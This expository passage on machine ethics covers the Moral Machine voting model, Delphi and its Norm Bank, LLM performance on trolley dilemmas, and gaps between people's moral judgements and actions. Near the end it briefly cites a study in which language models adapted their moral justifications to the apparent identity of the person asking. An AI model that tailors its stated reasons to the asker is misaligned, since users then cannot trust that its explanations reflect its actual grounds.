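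The system first describes each outcome $x$ by 23 numbers. These include a count of each type of character, the total number of characters, and whether they are passengers or pedestrians. It then learns a list of weights $w_i$ for each voter $i$, one for each number, and gives the outcome a score of $w_i\cdot x$. Voters are more likely to choose an outcome the further its score is above that of the alternative $z$:

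$$P_i(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(w_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ comes from the normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 84% and a difference of 2 into 98%, so it does much the same job as the exponential formula in inverse reinforcement learning. To fit the weights, the program looks for those that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible. If the voter chose $x_j$ and rejected $z_j$ in dilemma $j$, it maximises

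$$\sum_j \log \Phi\big(w_i\cdot(x_j-z_j)\big)$$

Next, the system averages the weights of all $N$ voters:

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

The system averages the 1.3 million models in advance because there is no time to consult them all once a car's brakes have failed. The car then only has to calculate the score $\bar w\cdot x$ for each outcome it can still bring about and choose the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues call this final step a vote. They proved that if the population's preferences follow the averaged model, the highest-scoring outcome is a winner under nearly every common voting rule, so nobody has to decide which voting rule the car should use.

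Each voter answered only about 14 dilemmas on average, fewer than the 23 weights to be learned for each individual model. In simulations with only ten features, the method found the right collective choice 84% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92% of the time with 100. The researchers accept that 14 may be too few and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

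Several of the researchers also helped apply the method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. This is a better setting for the method than a viral website because the voters knew the subject and had a stake in the result.

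### Three voters and two dilemmas

Suppose a simplified system counts only how many people an outcome saves and how many of them are children. Two voters care only about the number of people, so their weights are (1, 0). A third cares only about children, so that voter's weights are (0, 1). The average of the three voters' weights is (2/3, 1/3).

| Who is saved | Features (people, children) | Score for voters 1 and 2 | Score for voter 3 | Score with average weights |
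|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adults | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| One child | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Five adults | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Four children | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

If the car can save either two adults or one child, averaging the voters' scores makes it save the adults, against the third voter's preference. If it can save either five adults or four children, it saves the children, although the other two voters prefer the adults. In this second case, the third voter's scores for the two groups differ by 4 and the other voters' scores differ by only 1 each, so one strong preference outweighs two weak ones.

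A full vote would instead have chosen the five adults. By the formula, each of the first two voters has an 84% chance of choosing them and the third has almost none, so the adults would get 56% of the vote on average. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the two methods using the real voters' models. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes, the averaged weights gave the same result as a full vote 98.2% of the time. With ten outcomes, the methods agreed 95.1% of the time.

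This is good evidence that averaging loses little. But the same learned models produced both results, so the test can't show whether those models represent what the voters think.

### Who answered

The Moral Machine's visitors were not a random sample of the world's population. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues reply that no ordinary survey could have tested nine factors in so many countries. When they reweighted the American answers to match the US population, every effect kept its direction and rank except the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious visitors also leaned the same way on all nine factors, though to different degrees.

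The replies are fairly convincing for the broad pattern in countries with many visitors. They are less helpful for the voting system, which gives every voter equal weight. The country samples in the 2018 analysis ranged from 101 people to 448,125, so in a simple average the country with the largest sample would count more than 4,000 times as much as the one with the smallest. A car using that average would mostly follow the preferences of people in countries where the website was popular, and the differences between the clusters would disappear.

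### The answer people couldn't give

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose a group to kill, and could not say that the car should ignore gender or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this restriction affected people's answers. They asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK how to program cars, using one question for each factor. Half had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. On gender, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group chose to save women over men, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

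Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's answer options. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. An equally accurate wording would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% of people still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status.

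Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after a session to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most people still favoured the young. The sliders started from positions estimated from each visitor's own choices, which may have kept some people close to their earlier answers, but the pattern was similar among those who had moved the slider in question.

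Both methods indicate that most people want a car to treat victims equally regardless of gender, fitness or status. A system that learns weights for these features from forced choices will therefore discriminate in ways its voters would reject. Status is the clearest case, because the same visitors favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but favoured equal treatment on the sliders. The evidence on age remains divided. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment in the first study, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the people asked.

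### Perspective and time to think

People's answers also depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans whether to sacrifice one passenger or one pedestrian. Of those told to imagine being the passenger, 32.4% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 30.7% of observers and 22.8% of those told to imagine being the pedestrian. People favoured themselves a little, but most of those who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger.

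Time made a bigger difference. With five seconds to answer, 21.5% of people sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds. However, the researchers excluded about a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly in the five-second group or too quickly in the 30-second group. The people left in the two groups may therefore have differed in more than the time they were given.

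Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may not have thought hard about their answers, but expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging would cancel out random carelessness, but it would not remove an influence that pushes everybody in the same direction, as haste seems to, however many people voted.

### Certain deaths and rare crashes

A real car would have to estimate who is in front of it and how likely each person is to die. Awad and colleagues concede that the certainty in their dilemmas is unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. Engineers could multiply each person's weight by the probability of their death, but the answers don't show whether people would accept that. Someone who would save two adults over one child may not want to expose the child to a 60% risk of death to spare two adults a 40% risk each.

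Critics also say that such crashes are too rare to matter. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare they are, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that society has to agree on a rule in advance even if the crashes are rare. This shows that a car needs some rule, but a very simple one might do, such as braking no matter who the people are. Awad and colleagues also note that cars will more often have to divide up risks when nobody is certain to be harmed, as when deciding how much room to leave a cyclist. The dilemmas provide little information about that kind of decision.

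Nor do the answers establish what the same people would do at the wheel, which is a question about the judgement-action gap.

### How much a minority gets

In the example with three voters, the third voter lost one dilemma and won the other. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how often a minority wins in general. They assumed two groups whose members all agree with each other, gave every list of weights the same length, and counted only dilemmas on which the groups disagree. If the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population and the angle between the two groups' weights is $\theta$, the average lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's weights, where

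$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority wins a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputes. The third voter, a minority of one third at an angle of 90°, would win 30% of them, slightly less than a proportional share. The fraction falls as the disagreement grows, to 25% at 120° and 16% at 150°.

The majority can do even better by misreporting its preferences. Suppose the first two voters claim weights of (0.87, −0.5), as if saving children counted against an outcome. With the third voter's (0, 1), the average becomes (0.58, 0), which gives no weight to saving children, as the first two wanted. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the groups reach a stable state, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

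Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to manipulate the model, since their answers would not decide how any car behaved. Manipulating a model through 13 dilemmas is also harder than doing so by stating the weights directly, which is how the proof assumes people report their preferences. The danger would be greater if a government announced that a poll would decide how cars behave.

The alternatives also have problems. Taking the median of each weight gives individuals no reason to lie, but in this two-group case the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Following one randomly chosen voter would give the minority exactly its share and give no one a reason to lie, but economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues think better voting rules won't be enough, and that people with conflicting values also need ways to discuss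 them.

### Language models in the same dilemmas

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave the dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models mostly shared people's preferences for saving humans and larger groups, but tended to make more uncompromising choices than people did.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. For each of six factors, it measured how often a model saved one group, such as the young or the larger group. It then calculated the distance between the model's six percentages and people's, on a scale from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 25 percentage points on each factor. GPT-4o Mini was furthest from people, mainly because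 it nearly always chose the same way. It saved humans over pets every time, for example, while people sometimes saved the pet. The models matched people about as closely in languages with few speakers as in widely spoken ones.

These results depend partly on how researchers ask, so a single test of this kind is weak evidence of any stable preference in a model. Many models refuse to choose who should die, so Jin and colleagues began the answer for them, with words to the effect that the car should save a particular group. When they reworded dilemmas in five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five answers agreed in 76% of cases. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), which tested five models in ten languages, singled out Llama 3 as far from human values and reported that it preferred to save fewer people.

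bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared 52 models with people on all nine factors, using average effects. Larger open models tended to be closer to people, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. GPT-4 came closest, with a distance of 0.6 for its best version, though it too exaggerated. Its effect for humans over pets was above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. The distance $D$ fell slowly with the number of parameters $S$:

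$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people on average, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Size explained only half of the variation in distance, and the sizes of the commercial models were estimates.

Takemoto describes a smaller distance as better moral judgement, but it only means that a model's answers are more like those of the website's visitors. Jin and colleagues are more careful, and say that the human data describe responses without prescribing how a system should act. A model that followed the German rule would ignore age, status, fitness and gender, for which people's average effects are about 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Even if it matched people perfectly on the other five factors, its distance from them would be

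$$\sqrt{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.62$$

The best version of GPT-4 is about the same distance away, so the score can't distinguish a model that treats victims equally on principle from one that is fairly close to people's preferences but exaggerates some of them.

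## How does Delphi learn to predict everyday moral judgements?

Delphi covers ordinary conduct, such as ignoring a phone call or mowing the lawn at night, whereas the Moral Machine collected judgements about a single kind of emergency. A user types a short description, and Delphi predicts how people would judge it. For "helping a friend" it predicts "it's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news" it predicts "it's bad". Researchers mainly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put a demonstration online in 2021. The main account is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025). Their earlier preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment* (2022), contains details that the journal version leaves out.

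### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues built the bank by converting five existing datasets into queries and answers.

| Source | What people judged | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Actions in everyday situations | 1,449,000 |
| Moral Stories | A moral and an immoral way for a character to reach a goal | 144,000 |
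| Scruples | Which of two situations is more acceptable | 28,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Online posts that may be offensive | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short, clear-cut scenarios | 21,000 |

Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the items. Its situations come from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m."

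There are only 292,000 of these rules, so each produced about five items on average. Jiang and colleagues added context to the actions, turned them into questions and reversed some of the rules. For example, "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" also appears as "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the correct answer "No, it is kind". The Norm Bank therefore contains far fewer independent judgements than items.

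ETHICS is a benchmark that Hendrycks and others published in 2020 to test what language models know about morality. It has five parts, on justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The Norm Bank uses only the short scenarios from the common-sense part. One of them, "My brother is in a wheelchair so I got him a skateboard", is labelled "wrong". Hendrycks and others deliberately avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so a model can do well on these scenarios without being good at predicting opinion on contested questions.

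Most of Delphi's training data come from a small group of people. Only 137 people worked on Social Chemistry, of whom 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The workers behind Moral Stories and Social Bias Frames were also mostly white, and ETHICS reports no demographic information about its workers. The Moral Machine had the opposite problem, with a huge number of voters but only a few answers from each.

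### From a query to a verdict

The researchers built Delphi on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used a version called UNICORN, which had extra training on common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on facts. For example, to judge somebody who tells a child to touch a live socket with a coin, one has to know that this is dangerous. The extra training improved Delphi's accuracy at telling acceptable from unacceptable actions only slightly, from 93.3% to 93.5%.

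Each training item is a query and an answer. Training adjusts Delphi's parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, much as Noothigattu and colleagues fitted their voters' weights. But those researchers chose the features that described each crash, while Delphi receives the words of the query and has to learn which ones matter.

Delphi accepts two main kinds of query. In the free-form mode, the user describes an action or asks about one, and Delphi answers with a class (good, bad or a matter of personal discretion) and a short phrase. In the yes/no mode, the user enters a statement, and Delphi predicts whether people in general would agree. For example, it responded to "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". The Norm Bank also has a third format, for comparing two situations, but the researchers did not intend people to use Delphi for this.

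Given the free-form query "killing a bear", Delphi converts the words into numbers, calculates which answer is most probable, and writes out "it's wrong" piece by piece. The added words in "killing a bear to save a child" change the probabilities, and the answer becomes "it's okay". For "killing a bear to please a child", the answer is "it's wrong" again.

Whatever Delphi has learned about bears, children and excuses is spread across its 11 billion parameters. It never looks up a rule against killing or compares the bear's life with the child's. The three answers suggest it has learned that saving someone excuses more than pleasing someone does, but nobody can check this by reading the parameters.

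### What the accuracy figures measure

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's predictions matched crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on items it had not seen in training. The preprint's results table suggests that this figure comes from a more lenient measure. In the table, 92.8% is the average of Delphi's scores for free-form answers (91.2%) and yes/no answers (94.3%), and each score is the share of answers that at least two of three new raters found plausible. Delphi chose the correct one of the three classes 80.4% of the time. Counting "good" and "discretionary" as one class raises this to 93.5%, but always choosing the more common of the two resulting classes would score 66.1%.

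GPT-4 scored 79.5% on the Norm Bank, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But Delphi had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on about 1.4 million items in the same format, while GPT-4 was given no examples. The much weaker GPT-3 reached 82.8% when the researchers put 30 examples in its prompt. Some of GPT-4's errors may therefore have come from the lack of examples showing what sort of answer the test required.

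In a test with a smaller base model, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 items. Training on the full set raised accuracy to 93.2%. The base model had probably already learned a good deal about people's moral opinions from ordinary text, and the first examples mainly taught it how to express them.

The variety of the examples also mattered. The researchers trained one model on bare actions alone, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second model scored 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for the first, which had seven times as many examples.

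High scores on unseen Norm Bank items may not carry over to other material, because those items come from the same datasets as the training items. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) notes that language models trained on human moral judgements generalise poorly from one domain to another. To test Delphi on other material, its researchers also wrote 259 new situations, starting from simple actions and adding or changing the context. Delphi answered "it's rude" to "mowing the lawn late at night", but "it's okay" when "if you live in the middle of nowhere" was added.

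Delphi was right on 88.7% of these situations. GPT-3 scored 72.6% with 30 examples in its prompt and 75.4% with three. The journal article reports only the larger gap, 16.1 points. When added context changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdicts always changed in the same direction, and by the same amount 74.5% of the time. This is better evidence that Delphi can handle context, though the researchers chose the contexts and may have preferred ones with a clear effect.

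### Human rights and local customs

To look for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi misjudged 1.3% of them, or about 105. The error rate was 6.1% for groups defined by social or economic position, with the most errors about poor, homeless and "lower-class" people. It was 1.8% for people from particular countries, with the most errors about people from North Korea, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

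When the researchers reworded the statements to include "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. The original wording mixed descriptive claims with normative ones. For example, the test counted agreement with statements of the form "homeless people are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled" as bias, even though agreeing might only mean recognising an injustice. The 15 or so failures that remained with "should" are harder to excuse, and involved homeless people and people from North Korea, among others.

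Delphi also judged some foreign customs correctly but not others. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France, "rude" in Vietnam and "okay" in Qatar, and the researchers count the last answer as an error. It also answered "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. American crowdworkers would have had little reason to write a rule about this. A recording of a few family meals in India would probably have contained the necessary information, since people would be eating with their right hands.

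### Verdicts without reasons

Some of Delphi's strangest errors came from small changes in wording. The preprint lists several.

| Query | Delphi's answer | Changed query | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:15 pm | Okay | Practising drums at 12:30 pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Performing genocide | Wrong | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |

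The training items contain verdicts but rarely the reasons for them. A model can get most of the verdicts right by learning which phrases tend to go with approval, such as "creates jobs", which usually describes something good. A person who condemns genocide because it kills people knows that any jobs it creates are irrelevant.

Delphi may have answered the bear query correctly in the same way. "To save a child" is also associated with approval, and in that case it happens to be a good reason for killing the bear. The correct answer therefore doesn't show that Delphi had learned the reason, and more queries of the same kind wouldn't show it either. Testing this requires cases like the genocide query, where the phrase is associated with approval but doesn't justify the act.

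In the preprint, the researchers attribute such inconsistencies to the systems' lack of any mechanism to enforce consistency. They also blame poor language understanding for some errors, such as the answer "rude" for telling someone to "break a leg". This explains the error about the idiom but not the one about genocide, since Delphi had judged genocide correctly without the added phrase. They list getting a model to explain its verdicts as an open problem.

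Critics, including Talat and others, argued that a system trained on conflicting judgements could not produce a coherent morality. The Delphi researchers replied that moral philosophers also start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. Philosophers do start there, but they then revise their intuitions in response to reasons, and the researchers concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts this way.

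The other parts of ETHICS test reasons more directly. In the justice part, for example, people found "I deserve to take a spa day because I got a bonus at work" reasonable, but rejected the same claim with the reason "because my friends took a spa day". A model gets credit only if it correctly judges all four items in a group of similar ones, or all five in the part on virtues.

After training on 100 examples for each part, Delphi got 55.6% of the groups right on justice, 49.6% on duties and 29.5% on virtues. A group counts as right only if every item in it is right, so if errors were independent, 55.6% on justice's groups of four would mean about 86% on single items. UNICORN, which had the same training except for the Norm Bank, scored 47.6%, 24.7% and 20.1%. So training on verdicts taught Delphi something about reasons, but on a harder set of questions its scores fell to 43.3%, 31.0% and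 18.2%.

### Delphi+ and the limits of more data

The researchers first tried to improve Delphi by adding data where it did badly. The public demonstration had received over four million queries, and they selected 78,131 of these, many of them about gender, race or other identities. At least three crowdworkers checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 new pairs of queries and answers. Where the workers disagreed, the researchers kept the different answers. They then trained a new model, Delphi+, on these pairs and the Norm Bank together.

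Delphi+ failed on 0.7% of the human-rights statements, about half Delphi's rate, and on 0.1% of those worded with "should". For groups defined by social or economic position, the failure rate fell from 6.1% to 2.0%. Accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed almost the same. The improvement is real, but the researchers selected the new data with identity in mind and then tested the model on identity. Adding data like this depends on someone noticing a problem first, and nobody can collect corrections for every irrelevant phrase that might be attached to a terrible act.

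### Adding rules to Delphi

The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi with explicit rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing, not causing pain and not deceiving. For the query "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and another program splits the query into "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
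2. Delphi gives a verdict on the query, each paraphrase and each part.
3. A common-sense model called COMET lists likely causes and effects of the event, for example that the person wanted to protect someone. The system counts words in this list that relate to Gert's principles, and rules turn the counts into further verdicts. If signs of protecting life outweigh signs of killing, for example, a rule returns "neutral".
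4. The system marks which verdicts contradict each other, and decides which to keep.
5. The majority of the remaining verdicts determines the answer, which in this case is "neutral".

In the fourth step, the system looks for the selection that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it drops it. For each contradictory pair, $x_{ij}$ is 0 if the system keeps both verdicts and 1 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the query and its paraphrases, and 1 for all others. Dropping a verdict with weight 3 therefore raises the weighted total only if that verdict contradicts more than three kept verdicts.

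This can correct an error like the one about genocide and jobs. Delphi's own verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was "neutral", but its verdicts on two paraphrases and on "mass genocide" alone were negative, as were six verdicts from the rules. If the neutral verdict contradicts all nine, dropping it loses 3 points and gains 9. The part "achieve a greater good" got a positive verdict, but the negative verdicts outweigh it, so the final answer is negative.

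On difficult queries from the public demonstration, Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi, but on a sample of the Norm Bank it was 2.0% less accurate. If these are percentage points, the hybrid gives more correct answers overall only when more than about 35% of queries are difficult. Below that share, it might still be the better choice if errors on difficult queries do more harm. With the hybrid, an engineer can also see which verdicts led to an answer and change a rule that gives wrong results.

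The rules still depend on counting words, so they capture reasons only crudely. Somebody also has to choose the rules. Jiang and colleagues used Gert's principles to show that the method works, without endorsing them, and another team could use different principles.

### How newer models compare

General-purpose models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 scored 79.5%. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2025 on 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. 555 Americans had rated how appropriate each behaviour was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per situation. The models predicted the average rating for each situation, and the researchers did not train them on these data.

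| Model | Average error (points out of 9) | Participants whose ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

These figures are not comparable with Delphi's 92.8%, because the models had to predict an average rating on a scale instead of a label. The comparison with humans was also uneven, because the models tried to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who knew exactly what others thought but disagreed would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings are largely estimates of a shared norm. That may be true of belching in an elevator, but it is less convincing for moral questions on which people know they are in a minority. Even so, an average error of less than one point is impressive for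 models that had no special training on a norm bank.

The four models tended to make the same mistakes. All overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, and three underestimated how acceptable they find reading in church. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.7 for the latter, but participants' average was 6.4, probably because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. The researchers suggest that some knowledge of norms may require experience that text doesn't provide, though they call this speculative. The participants were all American, so the study can't show whether the models would have done as well on the customs that Delphi missed.

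A model that predicts people's verdicts well may still give different ones when asked for its own. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a psychological questionnaire about which moral concerns, such as fairness or loyalty, matter to them. The models' answers differed from those of a representative national sample, and more capable models differed more. This is compatible with Strimling and colleagues' results, since a model can predict the average opinion without giving it as its own answer.

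Newer models can also give reasons, which Delphi could not. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people have rated models' moral justifications and advice at least as highly as those of professional ethicists. But it also cites a 2022 study in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, so a good explanation is not necessarily the reason for the verdict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models' moral judgements still shift with the language of the prompt, the framing of the question and the persona a model is told to adopt.

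## Do people do what they say is right?

The Moral Machine and Delphi learned from what people said, while the agents in the cooking study learned from what people did. If people always acted as they judge, both kinds of data would teach the same values, and a designer could use whichever was cheaper to collect. Psychologists have tested whether people act as they judge, and the results don't consistently support the common remark that people fail to practise what they preach.

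Some of the confusion arises because people use the same name for several different gaps. Suppose the cook who wrote "It is good to help a slower colleague" admits a few questions later that he wouldn't do it on a busy night. His judgement then differs from his predicted action. If he passes the onions after all when the busy night comes, his predicted action also differs from his real one. Averages can agree even when individuals' predictions and actions don't. A survey might find that half of all cooks say they would help, and a recording might show that half of them do, but they may not be the same cooks.

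### "Is it acceptable?" and "would you do it?"

In a 2013 study, Tassy and others gave 240 people a set of dilemmas. They asked some of them "Is it acceptable to…?" and the rest "Would you…?" The decision-maker's closeness to the victim affected answers to the second question more than answers to the first. Someone may think it acceptable in principle to sacrifice one person for several, and still say they would never sacrifice their brother.

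Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, cite this study for the idea that judgements and choices come from separate mental processes. They also mention a simpler explanation, that people consider more than what is morally permissible when deciding what to do.

Their earlier work compared judgements with real actions. Participants watched an animation that determined which children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal. They could make one child lose a meal instead of five, either by clicking a switch or by dragging the one child's photo into the path of the threat. More people judged it permissible to click than to drag, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people did each. A machine trained on the actions might therefore not learn that the method affects whether the act is permissible, as one trained on the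 judgements would. Even so, people's judgements were related to what they did.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

The largest gap between predicted and real action comes from an experiment in which doing the right thing cost money. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20 and introduced them to another volunteer, who was secretly working with the researchers. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to the other volunteer, and the full £1 stopped it. The participant then saw the volunteer's hand react on what seemed to be a live video. At the end, a random multiplier could increase the remaining money to as much as £200.

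These participants kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The researchers had also asked 88 people to predict how real and imagined choices would differ, and 74% wrongly expected people to do less harm when the choice was real.

The form of the question probably explains some of this gap. People who read the short description were asked whether they would spend their £20 to prevent the shocks or keep it. The reported average and spread are almost exactly what they would be if two of the 26 people had kept everything and the other 24 had kept nothing. In the real task, people could compromise by paying, for example, 40p a round, which would have reduced every shock and still left them with £12.

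In a second experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues had three more groups imagine the situation in increasing detail. One group read a longer description, and another worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. The third also met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock. People kept more money as the detail increased, and the third group kept about as much as the people playing for real, although the money and shocks at stake were still imaginary. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the lack of detail misled people more than the lack of real stakes did.

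The sample shock may explain why people who met the victim were less generous. Participants in the real task rated it only 3.25 out of 10 for pain, although it was the weakest on offer, and people who had only read the word "painful" may have imagined something worse. Colman and colleagues mention research showing that people can overestimate how bad an unpleasant sensation will be. If that happened here, some of the gap came from different beliefs about the shocks, and the two groups may have cared equally about the other person. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty telling beliefs from values when people keep their onions because they never noticed the request.

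### One mouse or five

Most research on moral dilemmas uses versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with mice. Students at Ghent University entered a room with two cages connected to a shock machine. The experimenter told them that in 20 seconds a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice in one cage, unless they pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse in the other. The machine delivered no shocks.

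Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button. Of a separate group of 83 who read a description of the same situation, only 66% said they would.

Colman and colleagues object that nobody in either group said whether pressing the button was right. The 18-point difference is therefore between predicted and real action, and the study can't show how far people depart from their moral judgement of that choice. Colman and colleagues also doubt that the students believed in the shocks. The students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Hindsight may have raised that figure, and most of the students had felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the 12 who had been completely certain made no difference to the main results. But many of the others still had doubts, and choosing what to do about a shock that might be fake is easier than choosing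 about a real one.

### When people do less than they predicted

The orphanage experiments produced the opposite result. When the choice was hypothetical, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants predicted that they would click so that one meal was lost instead of five. When the choice was real, 80% and 49% did. In their reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) point out that the experimenters had donated the meals, so the children gained overall whatever participants chose, and that the children were on another continent and would be affected only weeks later. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference reversed the gap.

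Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022), in *Ends versus Means*, found no gap between real and hypothetical choices. They worked with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India and saves one life, on average, for every €380 donated. Participants decided whether to sacrifice one patient's life to save three others. About 25% refused, both when real treatment depended on the answer and when the lives were hypothetical.

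| Experiment | Choice | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | Keep money while a stranger gets shocks | £1.53 of £20 | £12.52 of £20 |
| Bostyn and colleagues | Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Colman and colleagues, British participants | Take one child's meal to save five | 91% | 80% |
| Colman and colleagues, Chinese participants | Take one child's meal to save five | 73% | 49% |
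| Bénabou and colleagues | Sacrifice one life to save three | About 75% | About 75% |

People clearly behaved worse than they had predicted only in the first of these experiments, which was also the only one where they could profit from someone else's pain. In the others, participants had nothing to gain, and thoughtful people disagree about whether to sacrifice the one, so a higher real figure in those rows doesn't mean better or worse conduct. The evidence that people fall short of their principles is therefore strongest where self-interest is involved, as it is in passing onions.

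### Averages and individuals

FeldmanHall and colleagues and Bostyn and colleagues used separate groups for the real and imagined choices, so neither comparison could catch a single person saying one thing and doing another. The averages are a poor substitute. Suppose that 75 of 100 people say they would act, and 75 do act. Even if what each person said had nothing to do with what that person did, about 62 or 63 of them would match by chance:

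$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

Predictions can also be far too low on average and still rank people correctly. If everybody kept exactly £11 more than they had predicted, the people who predicted they would keep the least would still keep the least. A machine could correct the predictions by adding £11 to each.

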